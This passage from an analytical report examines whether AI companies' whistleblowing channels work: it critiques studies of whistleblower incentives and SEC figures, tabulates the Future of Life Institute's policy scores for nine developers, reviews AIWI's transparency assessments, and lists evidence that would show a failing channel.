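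Half of the 30 first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. In 12 of the 17 cases with enough evidence to judge, the person had doubted that anyone would act on the report. This is a good reason to measure trust in the channel as well as awareness of it.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations, and the cases support some of them much better than others:

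- **Rewards.** They want reporters to receive a percentage of any penalty, probably more than the SEC's 10 to 30%. Money seems to have been part of the motive in 27% of cases, and moral concern in at least 87%. Only four people used a process that could have paid them, so the recommendation depends mainly on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record.
- **Anonymity.** They want people to be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. Beri and Baker put the low number down to distress and to their choice of famous cases. At Safecall's hotlines, by comparison, more than half of reports are anonymous.
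- **Staffing.** This recommendation comes from the SEC's experience, not from the 30 cases. The agency received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift them.
- **Advice.** They propose a body that helps people decide whether they have reasonable grounds to report. They had the impression that many of the 30 were too distressed to decide well, and they cite a separate study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers had stress-related health problems.

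All 30 got a report out. Because the sample includes nobody who tried and failed to report, or who stayed silent, it cannot show that a reward or a promise of anonymity leads people to report when they otherwise wouldn't. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who stayed silent had faced, but that information was too sparse to publish.

Selecting famous cases probably distorts the retaliation figure too, because a whistleblower who is fired makes a better story than one who is thanked. With only 30 cases, finding four anonymous ones is consistent with a true anonymous share anywhere between about 5% and 30%, even within the lists the cases came from.

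### The "three quarters" who reported internally first

AIWI argues that internal channels matter because three quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise their concerns inside their organisations. The figure comes from the SEC's annual report to Congress for the 2021 financial year, but AIWI's version omits two qualifications.

According to the law firm Jackson Lewis's summary of that report, about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. Over 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or knew that people in the company were already aware of the violations, so some of them may never have reported internally. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Whistleblower Program Reports Stunning 2021 Results* also applies the figure to insiders, but doesn't mention that it includes people who only knew the company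 was already aware. Those counted in the 75% made up roughly 45% of everyone the SEC paid that year, or about 49 of the 108 recipients.

The share also changes from year to year. In 2019 the SEC reported that seven of eight award recipients had told the company. In 2021 a larger share of successful insiders than before had skipped that step, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022). The series is hard to update because the SEC, which had published the figure in every annual report since 2014, left it out in 2022 without explanation, according to Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023).

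A bigger problem is that the sample includes only award recipients, and the SEC pays only for tips that lead to large sanctions. In the 2025 financial year it received about 27,000 tips, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, and paid 48 people, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). Awards come well after the tips, so the two numbers don't give a success rate, but recipients are clearly a tiny and unusual group. The sample also leaves out people who kept quiet and those who had no need to go to the SEC because their company fixed the problem.

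Two hypothetical industries show how much this can hide. In each, 1,000 employees discover a fraud, and for simplicity the SEC rewards everyone who reports it to the agency.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Report internally | 900 | 300 |
| See the company fix the problem | 870 | 0 |
| Go on to the SEC after reporting internally | 30 | 300 |
| Go straight to the SEC | 10 | 100 |
| Tell nobody | 90 | 600 |
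| Share of award recipients who first reported internally | 75% | 75% |

Internal channels work very well in industry A and not at all in industry B, yet the SEC would publish the same percentage for both. The real figure shows that many people who reported to the SEC had reported to their employer first. It is not an estimate of how many AI company staff would report internally first, or of how often doing so would help.

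AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. This figure should be read with similar caution, because if about 90% of all whistleblowers start internally, they would make up about 90% of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than reporting externally.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

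The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, scores developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. It took most of them from the EU Whistleblower Directive, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. They fall into five categories:

- **Channels:** who may report, whether they can find the policy, what it tells them about outside authorities, the choice of channels, two-way anonymous contact, an outsourced channel, a separate route for complaints about executives, and a clear scope
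- **Protections:** confidentiality, public disclosure as a last resort, a list of forbidden reprisals, monitoring for 12 months after a case, exceptions to non-disclosure agreements, a good-faith standard, and protection for those who handle reports
- **Investigation:** an impartial recipient, a receipt within seven days, feedback within three months, qualified investigators, and a right of appeal
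- **Governance:** measures of effectiveness, rules on keeping data, secure records, training, and independent certification
- **AI provisions:** protection for reporting breaches of safety frameworks, for going to AI safety bodies, for exposing deception of evaluators or regulators, and for reporting poor risk management or security

The table gives the July 2026 scores by category, with the overall scores from Future of Life Institute data of November 2025 for comparison.

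| Company | Channels | Protections | Investigation | Governance | AI provisions | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
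| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The governance column is the most relevant to whether a channel works. All nine companies scored 0 both for measuring effectiveness and for checking on reporters for a year after a case. Meta's governance score of 2 comes entirely from its training programme.

Some of the changes since November reflect real improvements. OpenAI's new policy raised its scores from 0 to 10 for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving feedback within three months. Anthropic's score for accessibility rose from 0 to 10 after it published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but its score for a separate route for complaints about executives fell from 7 to 0.

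Meta's rise is less convincing. Its AI provisions went from 0 to 8, although it told the Future of Life Institute that its protocol for reporting breaches of its safety framework was still under development. The institute thinks Meta's practice undermines its scores. Meta obtained an arbitration order that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with $50,000 due for each breach.

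Other changes in scores probably reflect the available evidence rather than changes at the companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta each dropped from 10 to 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, and all three are unlikely to have removed the same feature within eight months. The institute gives 0 wherever it finds no information, so a 0 may mean only that a document doesn't mention something. Anthropic's score for measures of effectiveness had earlier fallen from 7 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) to 0 four months later.

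The order of the top three means very little. The overall score is an average of the five categories, so each of the four AI criteria counts twice as much as each of the eight channel criteria. Google also scored 10 on all four AI criteria but received 9 for the category, and a 10 would have put it first.

Above all, these scores rate only documents and companies' own survey answers. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their own grades have the same weakness, because written commitments may not match practice. They also found that seven of the twelve companies made no commitment to involve internal auditors, who would be the obvious people to check this.

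### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessments

AIWI grades how much a company publishes about its reporting system, not how well the system works. At Level 0, a company says that it has a policy and gives a contact address. Level 1 requires it to publish the whole policy, including who may report, how investigations run and what rights people can enforce. Level 2 requires it to publish results, good or bad, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, reporters' satisfaction and survey evidence of trust.

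AIWI puts OpenAI at Level 1, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI at Level 0. Anthropic's rating looks out of date because the company has published a policy, though that policy covers only part of what staff might report. None of the six has reached Level 2. Companies in other industries reach it more often. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their cases.

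AIWI also reviewed the quality of OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the 13-page replacement at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the feedback. AIWI still found no route of appeal, no clear independence from executives, no assurance that staff could enforce the promise not to retaliate, and no sign that anyone measures how the system performs. It called this assessment preliminary.

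There is little evidence on what staff think. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a "large share" did not know or understand their company's internal system, but it gives no sample size. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, but it is unclear how many others share that view.

A larger survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, may help. It asks how companies evaluate concerns and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gives neither results nor the number of respondents. People choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, so the answers may not represent any one company. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" on the page but then says it monitors metadata to detect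 false responses, which might deter nervous employees.

AIWI is a campaigning organisation whose post *Call on AI Companies* launched a public demand that developers publish their policies and results. It has an interest in showing that present systems are poor. Its findings may still be right, and it shared its criticisms with OpenAI before publishing them. The Future of Life Institute signed that demand, and AIWI uses the institute's data in its own evaluations, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

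Companies have sometimes made outside research difficult. AIWI told Transformer that an AI company it did not name sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal channels.

Press stories are another rough measure. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Some may have tried an internal channel first, and others may never have considered it. A developer could check whether its own channel had received the same concern before the story appeared.

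### Signs that a channel is failing

Developers publish almost none of the evidence below, but an external committee, an evaluation organisation or a regulator could ask for it.

| Sign | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Staff don't know about the channel or would not use it | The latest anonymous survey, with its exact questions, response rate and results by department |
| Reports wait unread, or get a quick reply that settles nothing | Dates of arrival, first substantive reply and closure for every case, with names removed |
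| Investigators hardly ever find anything wrong | A sample of closed files for an outside specialist to review |
| People who report tend to leave or fall behind | Departures, pay and reviews a year later, compared with colleagues at the same level |
| Accused managers can see or close reports about themselves | Access records for a sample of cases, and the results of a test report about a senior manager |
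| Journalists or regulators hear of problems that the channel never received, or that it dismissed | A list of concerns that became public, matched against earlier internal reports |
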